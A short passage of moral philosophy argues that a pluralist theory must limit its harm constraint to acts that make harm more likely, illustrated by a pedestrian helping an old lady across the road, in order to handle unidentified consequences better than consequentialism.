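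The pluralist also needs to limit the constraint on harm, preferably to acts that make harm more likely. With both limits, pluralism handles unidentified consequences better than consequentialism does. Without the limit on the harm constraint, it does worse even in the easiest case. A consequentialist can still advise the pedestrian to help the old lady across the road, but a pluralist who gives extra weight to every remote harm would have to advise the pedestrian to stay at home.
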